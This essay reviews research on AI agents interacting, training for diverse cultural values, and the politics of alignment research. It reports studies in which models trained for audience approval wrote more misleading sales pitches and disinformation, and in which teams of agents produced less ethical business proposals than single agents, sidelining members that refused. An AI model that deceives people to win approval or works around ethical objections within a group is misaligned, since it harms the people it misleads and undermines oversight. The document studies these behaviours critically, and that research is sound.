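The models wrote sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories. For each item, a model wrote two versions. Twenty people with different personalities, all simulated by GPT-4o-mini, commented on them and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model to imitate the version that most of the audience preferred. In a variant, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

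After training with comments, the models beat their untrained versions in 50.5% to 57.5% of contests, depending on the model and the task. El and Zou used GPT-4o to look for harmful content, and human evaluators checked its accuracy. The table gives the percentage of messages with each problem before and after this training:

| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
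| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Elections: populism | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |

Nine of the ten rates went up, even though El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. One model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, a detail that wasn't in the product description. A post changed the reported death toll of a bombing from "at least 78" to 80.

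Many of the increases are small in absolute terms. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose by 188.6%, but that amounts to about three more posts in every hundred. The 40% rise in Qwen's sales misrepresentation is about four more pitches among 1,024 products. Disinformation in Llama's social media posts fell by more than a quarter while the posts became more popular.

El and Zou's abstract also pairs figures that shouldn't be paired. It links a 6.3% gain in sales to a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the full results show the two figures come from different training methods. Its election figures combine Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism.

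Real people also chose the trained Llama's sales pitches over the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, so the training did make the model more persuasive to them. In most cases, training for popularity also made the models somewhat less honest without anyone asking for it. These results are weaker evidence about what happens when aligned systems interact, because each model competed only with its own alternative answers during training. A monopolist that trained a model to please customers might get the same result.

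### Groups that behave worse than their members

In a second experiment, reported in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the same 12 jobs to a single AI agent and to a team of agents running on the same model.

In ten of the jobs, the team worked as a consultancy with managers, specialists and interns who emailed one another. The single agent got a list of the same roles and had to imagine their discussion. Shen and colleagues based these jobs on cases brought by American regulators. In one, a regional bank wants to grow and increase its profit margins. Countrywide Financial had pursued the same goals through discriminatory lending, which led to a $335 million settlement.

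In the remaining two jobs, the agents wrote software. One program had to recommend news articles, and false articles tended to attract more readers. The other had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, and treating a patient cost eight times as much as sending them home.

AI judges scored the consultancy's proposals on business value and ethics, with the ethics criteria adapted from Anthropic's published constitution for Claude. The software jobs had measurable results, such as the share of sepsis cases missed. Across all 12 jobs, teams running on Claude Opus 4.1 did better on average than single agents on business goals and worse on ethics.

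On the ethics scale, which runs from 1 to 7, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams. Part of the gap arose because single agents refused more jobs, and a refusal got a perfect ethics score. But without the refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points. On a plan to increase painkiller sales, for example, single agents averaged 5.16 and teams 3.42. Human annotators who rated 74 proposals blind also scored single agents higher, although their ratings correlated only moderately with the AI judges' (0.57).

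The teams' emails show how a group can act without the scruples its members have. When some agents refused to take part, the others stopped emailing them and carried on, so the refusals had little effect on the final proposal. Agents that worked on a narrow piece of a job also tended to overlook the ethical limits on the whole job. Simple forms of review didn't eliminate these problems. The problems arose without competition, since the agents in each team shared a goal.

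Shen and colleagues chose jobs in which profit and ethics conflict, and they don't claim that every model behaves this way. They conclude that developers should test teams of agents separately from the models they run on. Even their limited claim supports this, because a company that had tested only the single agent would have expected much better behaviour than it got from the team.

### What the group studies leave open

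Großmann reviews this study and others on groups of agents. In one of the others, pressure to conform pushed a population of agents towards the opposite of their default opinion. In another, changing the order in which agents interacted substantially changed what the group decided, although the models and prompts stayed the same.

He concedes that none of these studies shows that the individual agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. The painkiller scores support this, since a single agent working alone averages 5.16 out of 7, which already falls short of the constitution. The experiments show that a group can behave worse than its members would separately, but they don't show that perfectly aligned agents would cause harm together.

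A company choosing what to test can ignore this distinction, because every model it can buy is imperfectly aligned. The distinction matters more to a researcher choosing what to work on. If the trouble comes mostly from faults in individual models, training each model better should remove most of it, as Christiano and Shulman would expect. If it comes from how agents divide up their work and respond to one another, much of it will remain. An experimenter could test this by giving the same jobs to a series of increasingly well-aligned models and checking whether the gap between teams and single agents shrinks.

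Großmann expects that developers will have to establish alignment again at each level, first for a model, then for a team of models, and then for the society in which many teams and people interact. He doesn't think aligning groups will be enough, because groups also affect institutions and respond to changing incentives.

### Teaching AI to cooperate

If the claim holds, researchers should study how AI systems deal with one another as well as how each deals with its owner. Allan Dafoe and colleagues proposed an agenda for this in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020). They want AI to get better at understanding what others want, communicating, and making commitments others can trust. They also want to study institutions that support cooperation.

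In the grant lottery, every applicant would be happy to send one application if the others did the same. Cooperative assistants might discover this, promise to send one each and let the others check that they kept the promise. Or a researcher might help the charity design a rule that is hard to cheat.

Critch thinks one more researcher could do more good working in this area than making alignment easier, since technology companies will keep trying to make their products do what they want anyway, though he wasn't asking existing alignment researchers to quit. He mentions smart contracts, programs that carry out an agreement automatically, as an example of a technical invention that has changed how people cooperate.

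Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, answered that people with aligned AI could ask it to design cooperative AI for them. Shulman agreed that smart, aligned systems could do this, and thought the more important bargains would come earlier, between the people developing AI. Christiano expected coordination between reasonably aligned AI systems to be much like coordination between people, so he saw more value in studying existing institutions than in experiments that train many agents together. These are good reasons to give cooperative AI a low priority if well-aligned systems arrive before people hand over important decisions, but Krueger's argument suggests that people may hand over those decisions first.

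Cooperation can also harm people who aren't part of it. The firms in the production web cooperate with one another extremely well, and two sales agents that agree to keep prices high are cooperating at their customers' expense. A researcher who teaches AI systems to make deals should measure how those deals affect the people left out, as well as whether the systems stick to them.

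## What experiments show about training for different cultures' values

An AI assistant that makes deals for people has to know what they want, which varies between cultures and often between neighbours. Philosophers have argued about whose values a model should follow. Machine-learning researchers have tested whether training can capture differing values, and whether trying to do so improves a model or just makes more work for its developers. Their experiments suggest that a developer can train for differing values fairly easily if the training data contain the differences. They give much less support to claims that a model shares a particular country's values.

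### Three ways to accommodate disagreement

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defined three forms of pluralism that later researchers have widely adopted. An *Overton pluralistic* model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time. A *steerable* model faithfully adopts a viewpoint on request, such as that of a religion or a political party. A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

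Suppose 60% of the people in a town think adult children should take in their ageing parents, and 40% think they needn't. A developer trains a model on the majority's preference, so it always gives the first answer. The *total variation distance* measures how far the model is from the town. It adds up the gaps between the model and the town for each answer, then halves the total:

½ × (|1 − 0.6| + |0 − 0.4|) = 0.4

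A model that gave the first answer in 60% of conversations and the second in 40% would have a distance of zero. But if people want to hear their own view, it would please fewer of them, because its answer would match a random user's view only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

| | Distance from the town | Users who hear their own view |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives the majority's answer | 0.4 | 60% |
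| Answers at random in the town's proportions | 0 | 52% |
| Steered to each user's view | 0 | 100% |

An Overton pluralistic model would give everyone both answers, and neither column describes that well. It may still be the best choice for a woman who wants advice about her mother, since a model steered to her view would only tell her what she already thinks. A researcher who wants to try out an opinion poll before paying to run it needs the model that gives each answer as often as the town's residents do.

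Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that each form has problems. A model that presents every reasonable answer can make a weak view look as well supported as a strong one. Steering can reduce a culture to a stereotype. A model that matches a population will repeat harmful opinions as often as people in that population hold them. Someone also has to choose the population, which is hard for a chatbot with users all over the world.

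The model may also change the population. If the majority-trained model persuades a quarter of the town's minority, the split becomes 70 to 30 and the distance falls to 0.3, although the model has not changed. Großmann calls this kind of effect *performative target shift*. A developer who measured only the distance would think the model had become more representative.

### What ordinary training does to the range of answers

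Sorensen and colleagues compared several language models before and after the training that was meant to align them. They used questions from GlobalOpinionQA, which Durmus and colleagues had assembled in 2023 from the World Values Survey and polls by the Pew Research Center. The table shows how far some of the models' answers were from people's answers, using a measure called Jensen-Shannon distance, on which zero means a perfect match:

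| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (13B), United States | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Llama 2 (13B), Japan | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Gemma (7B), United States | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| Gemma (7B), Japan | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| GPT-3, United States | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| GPT-3, Japan | 0.42 | 0.43 |

The researchers also tested other models, German opinions and a personality questionnaire. In 23 of the 24 comparisons, the trained model was further from people than the untrained one. Americans and Japanese were only 0.26 apart, so even the untrained models in the table were further from either country than the two countries were from each other.

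A plausible explanation is that learning to predict text encourages a model to produce each answer about as often as people write it, but nothing in the later training on human ratings preserves those proportions. Durmus and colleagues had also found that trained models concentrated on a few answers where people's answers were more spread out.

These models are old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. The loss of variety isn't always a fault, since a customer-service chatbot should tell everyone the same thing about refunds. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) also mentions the view that ordinary training is compatible with Overton pluralism, because long answers typically include several perspectives.

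Researchers have begun to train for pluralism directly. An earlier system, Modular Pluralism, combined a main model with separate models for different communities and another to summarise their views. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) claims that a single small model can learn to present the range of views by itself, which would take much less computing power. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) observes that many researchers have measured the mismatch between models and human populations, but few have tried to reduce it through training. It proposes using detailed data on people's values, rather than assuming that a model of Republicans, for example, represents real Republicans well.

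### Can anyone measure a model's culture?

The usual way to measure a model's cultural values is to give it a survey that people in many countries have already answered. In 2024 Tao and colleagues found that GPT models' answers consistently favoured self-expression, but varied in how secular or traditional they were. Telling a model to answer as someone from a particular country brought its answers closer to the values of some countries, but for others it didn't help or made the match worse. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models gave very similar answers for every country. These answers were near the middle of almost every scale and well away from the survey results, so a model like this will appear to understand any country whose people have middling views.

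In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell questioned whether such surveys measure anything stable. They gave five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions that people in 15 countries had answered. Sometimes they reversed the order of the options, or asked for the number of an option instead of its wording. These changes didn't affect what the questions meant, but they often moved the models' answers by more than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was the standard deviation between countries. Reversing the options could therefore change a model's answers by more than countries typically differ from one another.

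Khan and colleagues also had the models act as recruiters and choose between cover letters rewritten to reflect different cultural values. Asking a model to explain its reasoning before it rated the letters strongly affected some of its preferences, such as whether it favoured long-term or short-term thinking, but hardly changed its preferences about hierarchy. Even telling the model that it was a career coach instead of a hiring manager changed some of the results.

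In another test, Khan and colleagues re-examined a claim by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. The original study had made the model choose between countries. Khan and colleagues also found unequal preferences when they gave GPT-4o no neutral option. When they added one, the model chose it in every comparison among 11 countries. The forced choices may still reflect a slight bias that the model expresses only when it can't avoid choosing, but on their own they give a misleading picture of how it usually treats the question.

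Khan and colleagues then tried to steer the models towards particular countries. With a simple instruction, the models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from people's answers as countries' answers were from one another. The researchers also tried prompts that included examples, which they optimised using half of the questions, and the ratio fell to 1.94. Because the ratio was still above 1, a survey from Brazil, for example, would typically be a better guide to opinion in Nigeria than a model told to answer like a Nigerian.

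This comparison may be a little too strict, because a country's figures combine many people's answers while a model gives one answer at a time. A real Nigerian picked at random might also look unrepresentative. The improvement with better prompts also suggests that steering depends partly on giving the model enough information. Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers register their methods in advance and have others try to overturn the results, rather than concluding that cultural tests are worthless.

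### Models that resemble their makers

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures instead of giving them questionnaires. They used whichever of the six official United Nations languages each model supported. In a new conversation, they showed the model its own description and asked what the writer probably thought of the person. For example, Claude described Edward Snowden, who leaked details of American surveillance programmes, and then rated its description as neutral.

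American models working in English assessed Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favourably than Chinese models working in Chinese did. The Chinese models were mostly more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. The same model also gave different assessments when the researchers changed the language.

Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini was more favourable than xAI's Grok to figures associated with progressive values. Meta's models resembled Gemini, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's were closer to Grok. In China, Alibaba's model was more internationally oriented than Baidu's, perhaps because Baidu mainly serves the domestic market.

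The study has since appeared in the journal *npj Artificial Intelligence*, as Dolan (2026) reported in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*. The study's title still goes further than its evidence, because Buyl and colleagues didn't try to identify the cause of the differences. A Chinese model might praise Chinese leaders because its makers admire them, because the government requires it, or because the available Chinese text does. Each model also rated its own descriptions, so some of the differences may come from what each model rates as favourable.

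The results are still more convincing than a single survey answer. Averaging over thousands of people removes much of the randomness that troubled Khan and colleagues, though it wouldn't remove any consistent effect of the request's wording. The natural descriptions are also closer to what ordinary users ask for.

Like Ball and Hackemann, Buyl and colleagues prefer disclosure and a choice of models over enforced neutrality. They also suggest that governments might support models that reflect local views, but anyone building a national model would still have to deal with disagreements within the country.

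### Giving people a real choice

Training a model on people's choices between answers works badly if all the answers express the same values. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, while others would prefer a secular one. If every answer offered is secular, a religious person can only choose the one she dislikes least, and the model never learns what she wanted.

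The research team, most of whom worked at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests to a chatbot and chose among four answers to each. One answer was an ordinary response from Meta's Llama model, and the researchers selected the other three to express different values. People disagreed substantially within every country, so a model that perfectly matched the average Indian would still suit many Indians badly.

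The team then gave the same requests to 21 leading models. In English, nearly all of them favoured secular values and self-expression over tradition and security, and they covered only 41% of people's preferences. The bias was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models became more traditional in Hindi. (GPT-4o classified the models' answers, and on the answers the researchers had labelled themselves it was right 80% to 91% of the time.)

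The researchers got more varied answers by asking a model once for "four responses that represent diverse values" instead of asking it the same question four times. This raised the share of sets with at least one traditional answer from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one that emphasised security from 30% to 53%. People who preferred such answers would therefore be able to choose them more often.

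To test whether this improved training, the team tried to fine-tune two Llama models to favour each of the four values in turn. With ordinary sets of answers, the trained model expressed the intended value better than the original in only about half of the comparisons, which is no better than chance. Using answers from 21 different models didn't help. When a single model produced deliberately varied answers, the success rate rose to around 70% to 90%.

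An AI judge both chose the preferred answers for training and scored the results. It agreed with human labels 86% of the time on secular versus traditional values and 78% of the time on self-expression versus security. Using the same judge throughout made it fair to compare the different kinds of training data, but the success rates don't show that religious users would like the models. The experiment also taught each model one set of values, whereas a useful assistant would have to recognise when a user wanted comfort from religion and when that would be unwelcome. Zhang and colleagues don't recommend releasing models trained towards a single value.

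The published Community Alignment dataset contains 233,319 human comparisons collected with the new method. It is more than eight times as large as PRISM, previously the most diverse open dataset of this kind, and about two thirds of the comparisons aren't in English. At least ten people rated the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can check whether a 60–40 split reflects a lasting disagreement between groups. But the data come from the same five countries as the survey, none of them in Africa or East Asia.

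In this case, thinking about pluralism improved the technical work. The researchers found a flaw in a standard way of collecting data, and fixing it made all the training methods they tested work better. The change to the prompt cost almost nothing. Recruiting people in several countries cost more, since annotators earned $28 to $90 an hour, but a large AI company could easily afford it.

### Does keeping disagreement make a model less safe?

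A developer might worry that respecting everyone's values means tolerating abuse that some people don't mind. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested part of this concern in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* by asking 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to gender-related prompts. The answers came from a model without safety filters, so many of them were likely to be offensive.

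People who rated the same answer disagreed about 85% of the time. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did.

Ali and colleagues then trained seven fairly small models on different versions of these ratings. Training on women's ratings improved toxicity scores by 3.4 percentage points relative to training on men's. The choice of raters therefore affected how safe the models were, even though the definition of toxicity stayed the same.

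How the researchers handled disagreement among raters mattered more. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by roughly 53% more than using the majority's verdict on each answer, and a five-point scale reduced it by about 22% more than a yes-or-no rating.

That makes sense if offensive remarks tend to upset only some people. When two raters find an answer harmless and a third finds it very toxic, a majority vote discards the third person's rating. But the result may instead come from a difference in the amount of training data. The researchers had 5,475 toxicity ratings of 1,761 answers, and a majority vote leaves at most one verdict per answer. Unless they equalised the amount of data, the model that kept every rating had about three times as many examples to learn from. A fairer test would give both models the same number of examples.

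The study also gives reasons to be careful about training a model on a particular group's values. Members of the same group agreed only modestly, scoring 0.33 to 0.44 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A model trained on "women's values" is therefore trained on the views of women who often disagree with one another. Participants also rated about a fifth of the emotionally aware answers as toxic, so rewarding only emotional awareness would encourage some answers that the same people disliked.

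Jha and colleagues, who argue that the field's aims can conflict, also discuss efforts to stop models from flattering users. A developer could give a model better access to the facts and train it to contradict people who are wrong, which would help a user who has become convinced of a pseudoscientific theory. But it would also let a company's model override users' beliefs, and someone who worries about concentrated power might think the benefit doesn't justify that. The same training could make the model harder to steer toward a user's religious or political outlook.

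Großmann cites Jha and colleagues as having shown that such conflicts occur. They make a reasonable argument and suggest how other researchers could measure the conflicts, but they didn't run an experiment. In the one observed case they mention, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models performed better on some tasks but invented facts more often than its GPT-4.5 model on one test. That is a conflict between capability and reliability, and is little evidence about cultures.

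The evidence doesn't support a general rule that pluralism makes models less safe. Ali and colleagues found the opposite, though only with two rich countries and one sensitive subject. A model that adopts any viewpoint on request would be a harder test, because some viewpoints include hatred of other people, and the developer would have to decide which requests to refuse.

### Who decides after the public has answered

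Even a developer with excellent data has to decide how to combine people's judgments. Sorensen and colleagues suggest treating people as a jury. The developer estimates how each juror would score an answer, then combines the scores with a formula that can give more or less weight to the people who like the answer least:

combined score = (average of score^(1 − α))^(1/(1 − α))

When α is zero, this is the ordinary average. As α grows, low scores count for more, until only the unhappiest juror matters. (At exactly 1 the formula becomes the geometric mean.)

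Suppose the townspeople score two answers to the question about ageing parents. The 60% majority gives 10 points to a firm answer that favours its view, and the minority gives that answer 1. Everyone gives a balanced answer 6. The firm answer has the higher ordinary average, 6.4 to 6, but the balanced answer wins if α is above about 0.2. The scores are the same in both cases, so the choice of α decides which answer the chatbot gives.

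Some systems fix such a rule in advance and then apply it to the public's ratings. Community Notes, which Twitter introduced to correct misleading posts, relies on agreement between users who often disagree. DeepMind trained a language model to write consensus statements, and people preferred them to any statement written by an individual participant. Both systems are designed to find common ground, so they are less helpful when there isn't any.

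AI companies have been more cautious about sharing control of the rules for their main models. In August 2025 OpenAI published *Collective alignment*, a study in which it asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave. It compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that describes the behaviour it wants. Participants largely agreed with the document. Where they disagreed, OpenAI decided which changes to make, and it adopted some of those their answers suggested but not all.

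Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. The company consulted outside experts but wrote the document and made the final decision itself. In 2023 it had tried a more democratic approach, in which it asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles and vote on them, then trained an experimental model on the results.

Ali and colleagues object that methods based on a constitution bypass disagreement by fixing the principles in advance. But critics can at least read a written document and see what they are objecting to. When a company relies on thousands of private ratings instead, outsiders may not know whose views prevailed. Meta's researchers reduced that problem by publishing their data, and an outside advisory group had reviewed their plans. However, publishing the data doesn't oblige Meta to use it to train its products.

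These exercises can also miss the views of small groups, even when nobody intends to exclude them. In a perfectly representative survey of 1,000 people, a minority that makes up 1% of the country would have ten members. If six of them preferred one answer and four preferred another, the company would learn almost nothing about what the minority wants.

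## Whether political engagement costs researchers trust

A company that consults the public about its chatbot still decides whose answers count. An alignment researcher who thinks it decided badly can say so in public, lobby for a law, or support a politician who promises one. Any of these might help, but people who dislike her politics may start to doubt her technical results, and those results may get worse if she favours findings that suit her side.

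### From avoiding politics to avoiding power

Yudkowsky made the best-known case that politics damages judgement in *Politics is the Mind-Killer* (2007). He compared political arguments to soldiers. He argued that once people pick a side, they feel they must support every argument for it and attack every argument against it, because admitting a weakness feels like treachery. He advised writers to avoid political examples when others would do, but said he wasn't asking anyone to be apolitical.

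In 2021 Critch worried that readers had learned a broader lesson from the essay. It opens by observing that people "go funny in the head when talking about politics", and someone who doubts their ability to stay sane might avoid the subject entirely. Critch separated thinking about how power struggles play out from deciding what to do about them and from doing it. He argued that many people in the field fear manipulation, so they become averse to using power and then to thinking about it. He was more confident that the field had this weakness than that he had found the cause.

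Christiano replied that alignment researchers already think a lot about conflict. He guessed that under 2% of the papers at NeurIPS 2020, a leading machine-learning conference, were about situations with several AI systems, compared with 10–20% of the alignment community's work. He said that alignment researchers do avoid trying to shift power from one group to another, and he thought they had good reason. In his experience, arguments about who should have power derailed conversations about alignment perhaps ten times as often as discussions of conflict did.

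Critch agreed that the community did better than the average AI researcher, but he thought it should compare itself with the people who will shape the future. Those people tend to be very good at gaining power, a skill he thought the community mostly looked down on.

Both could be right, since someone can know a lot of game theory without knowing how a minister gets a bill through parliament. Christiano's percentages are also only impressions. But his distinction matters for trust, because a researcher can study a power struggle in private without anyone thinking she has joined it.

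### How the field looks to outsiders

In July 2024 Ngo published *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, in which he called the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking". He meant that it tends to do things that increase its power, whatever its motives. It raises a lot of money, seeks influence in governments and companies, tries to control how developers shape AI's values, and favours people who share its worries for jobs and grants.

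Ngo didn't think this was necessarily wrong, since nobody gets much done without some power. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a group seeks power for good or selfish reasons, because it would do much the same things either way. They therefore judge a proposal partly by who would gain from it, however good the arguments are. Ngo thought this was a sensible defence in a world where people often invent arguments to justify taking power. He blamed this defence for some of the hostility the field had met, including the rise of a movement to speed up AI and keep models open for anyone to use.

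In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, he advised working on legitimacy, for instance by informing the public or designing ways to stop anyone from gaining too much power through AI. He also wanted the field to care less about whether decision-makers already worry about AI and more about whether they are competent, because he expected more people to start worrying as AI improved.

Some readers were suspicious of Ngo because he worked at OpenAI and hadn't said so in the post. One complained that OpenAI was seeking more power than any group in history, and that much of what Ngo called power-seeking was an attempt to stop it. Ngo added a disclaimer. He would have risked losing trust over his employer even if he had never mentioned politics.

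Others doubted that the field was unusually power-seeking, and asked Ngo whether he was sure that groups like the Sierra Club or the Fabian Society were less so. Ngo pointed to the field's urgency, its focus on results and its reliance on elites, but he hadn't measured any of this. Another commenter argued that some of the field's organisations sought little power and didn't belong in the same group as the rest. Ngo compared this to an Episcopalian telling an atheist that Episcopalians have nothing to do with Baptists, when the differences seem much larger to members of either church than to everyone else.

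That comparison is also a problem for a critic of Ngo who wants to split the field into intellectual, political and capital arms. The political arm would learn from people who have regulated nuclear power and biotechnology, and would promote safety measures to legislators, who have a duty to avoid instability. Insurers could help because they already price hazards. The critic argues that even a regulator under the industry's influence affects the world more than a well-behaved community writing blog posts. That seems right, but the split is also supposed to let the intellectual arm keep its high standards while others do the politics. It would protect researchers' reputations only if the public could tell the arms apart.

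### Ngo's talk and its reception

Ngo called for more political thinking in a 2024 talk in Boston and published the transcript in March 2025. He said that AI safety had started to affect the world on a large scale, so it could now do harm on that scale too. Blocking open models might slow down research on how models work, and badly written rules might stop companies from using new safety methods. He cited environmentalism as a warning, accusing it of causing climate change by blocking nuclear power.

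He also described two groups that might fight over AI safety. One, which Ngo associated with Democrats, wants central control because it fears anarchy, in which anyone with a chatbot can make a biological weapon. The other, which he associated with Republicans and Elon Musk, wants to spread power widely because it fears that a few people will control AI and everyone else. He thought both had a point, and suggested designing AI rules with strong checks and balances, like those in the US Constitution, so that both groups could trust them.

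The audience's reaction is some evidence about whether political engagement reduces trust in researchers. On the forum LessWrong, one commenter objected that oil, gas and coal companies were already causing climate change. They also rejected Ngo's view of humanity as one team, and wanted the field to be ready to win power struggles if survival required it. Another pointed out that Ngo's advice to be virtuous doesn't tell people what to do, because it matters which virtues they have.

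But 16 of the 23 comments belong to a thread that started with Ngo's claim that Musk wanted a "maximally truth-seeking" AI. A reader called this a lie that Ngo had believed, and cited reports that someone had told Musk's chatbot, Grok, to ignore sources critical of Musk. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, offered to bet at even odds that within a year Musk would clearly endorse censoring his critics. Ngo conceded that he should have distinguished people's stated aims from their real ones. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research then joked about what counts as written evidence. Ngo took offence, then apologised and said he had been criticised from all sides.

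Ngo wanted to discuss how to bring two political camps together, but most of the discussion was about one politically divisive man. This is roughly what Yudkowsky would have predicted.

On another forum, a reader who admired much of Ngo's work wrote that parts of the talk sounded so much like right-wing talking points that he suspected Ngo of trying to win favour with the right. Ngo replied that the simplest explanation was that he, Ngo, was right-wing. He was willing to lose some listeners to change the minds of others more deeply. That may be a reasonable trade for a speaker, but the reader had said that he no longer knew how to engage with Ngo.

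Some of the damage came from ordinary mistakes on subjects outside Ngo's expertise. He said that the American economy had grown much faster than Europe's over about 20 years, and blamed European regulation. A reader answered that from 2000 to 2022 the American economy grew by 55% and the EU's by about 35%, but the American population grew by about 20% and the EU's by 5%. Growth per person was therefore about 29% in both:

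1.55 / 1.20 ≈ 1.29 and 1.35 / 1.05 ≈ 1.29

A listener who noticed the error might reasonably trust Ngo less on other political questions, but it is little reason to doubt his machine-learning research. People sometimes distrust a researcher's technical work because of his political mistakes anyway.

### Values already in the research

The philosopher Dung argues in *Values in science and AI alignment research* that alignment research involves political and moral judgements, even when researchers study only the technical question of how to make a system do what its designers want. If so, a researcher can't count on protecting her reputation by sticking to technical work. The paper is a manuscript that has not yet been peer reviewed.

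Part of Dung's argument concerns words like "aligned", "harmless" and "biased", which describe a system and judge it at the same time. His example is an influential Anthropic paper which reported that its training made models more capable without making them less aligned. Paid raters decided which answers were helpful and harmless. Suppose people underestimate how much long, careful answers help them, because reading them takes effort. Raters would then mark down some of the most helpful answers, and a model trained to please raters would be less aligned than the paper claims. Whether that happens depends partly on what we think "helpful" should mean.

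Dung also argues that researchers have to decide how much evidence is enough, which depends on how bad different mistakes would be. Suppose tests leave a chance *p* that a model is dangerous. If calling a dangerous model safe is *r* times as bad as calling a safe model dangerous, the researcher should call it safe only when:

p < 1 / (1 + r)

The limit is about 9% if *r* is 10 and about 1% if *r* is 100. Two honest researchers who agree that the chance is 5% will therefore reach opposite verdicts if one thinks a disaster would be 10 times as bad as a false alarm and the other thinks it would be 100 times as bad. A company that wants to release the model will prefer the first verdict, and a campaigner for strict rules will prefer the second.

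One reply is that researchers should report the 5% and let other people decide what to call the model. More generally, they could state every result as a conditional, such as "if the raters' judgements are right, this model is helpful". Dung accepts that this might work in some cases, but says that alignment researchers don't do it consistently. No abstract among the empirical studies he discusses describes any of the study's assumptions as ethical. He chose those studies himself, and he admits that confirming the pattern would take a much larger review. Listing every assumption also wouldn't be practical, so researchers would have to choose which ones to mention, and that choice is itself a judgement about what matters.

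Dung warns that researchers who present such judgements as purely scientific findings may unintentionally impose their values on the public. He also worries about funding, because companies that profit from AI do most of the leading alignment research. He compares the risk to tobacco companies funding researchers who denied that smoking caused cancer. But he doesn't want AI companies to stop doing this research, because they would probably spend the money on making their models more powerful. He recommends more public funding, openness about important value judgements, and citizens' panels, in which a representative group of people hears from experts and then discusses what researchers should assume.

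Dung thinks people should be free to enter the field because of their own moral beliefs, and that public opinion should constrain researchers only modestly. *Managing Values in Science* (2026) goes further and argues that systematically requiring scientists to follow democratically endorsed values would have significant drawbacks. In AI research, one difficulty is that voters change their minds, so a study of whether a model is biased might have to use one definition of bias before an election and another after it.

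Dung shows that avoiding politics doesn't make a researcher neutral, but he doesn't show that the public would trust her more if she were open about her values. People who learn that a safety test reflects the researcher's moral views may admire her honesty or stop trusting its results.

### Experiments on other scientists

Two experiments from outside AI suggest that it matters what kind of political statement a scientist makes.

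In October 2020 the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. In *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (2023), Floyd Jiuyun Zhang tested how the endorsement affected trust. He recruited more than 4,000 Americans and told a randomly chosen group about it. Trump supporters in that group said they trusted *Nature* much less than other Trump supporters did. They were also substantially less likely to ask for the journal's articles on how well COVID-19 vaccines worked, and they trusted scientists in general less. Biden supporters' trust rose only slightly, and most of the increases were not statistically significant. The endorsement had little effect on participants' views of the candidates.

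So *Nature* lost readers who might have needed its medical information and gained almost nothing politically. This is strong evidence against endorsing candidates, at least for an institution that people on both sides rely on.

For *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (2017), John Kotcher and colleagues showed each of 1,235 Americans one of six statements by a fictional climate scientist. Some statements gave only information, while others called for action or supported a particular policy. People found the scientist about equally credible in five of the six cases, including when he called for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants. They found him less credible only when he supported building more nuclear power plants. None of the statements significantly changed people's trust in climate scientists as a whole.

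The results don't really conflict, because supporting a policy isn't the same as supporting a candidate. In the climate experiment, people may also have expected a climate scientist to want less carbon dioxide, but been surprised or annoyed when he promoted nuclear power. If so, an alignment researcher who asks for safety tests would risk less than one who takes a position on a subject people don't associate with her. Ngo came closer to supporting a candidate, as *Nature* did, when he told his Boston audience that he had just posted an argument that a Republican victory would probably be better.

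Both experiments measured reactions to a single message, so they can't show what years of lobbying would do. They also studied members of the public, while alignment researchers may mostly need the trust of engineers and officials. Officials who read a researcher's technical papers might forgive an opinion that would put off a stranger, but they might also be quicker to punish her for criticising their party.

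### Will AI become a party issue?

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Opponents couldn't easily claim that so many people in the industry didn't understand the technology. But insiders attract the suspicion Ngo described, because people ask who would gain, as *Global Times* did about Amodei's essay.

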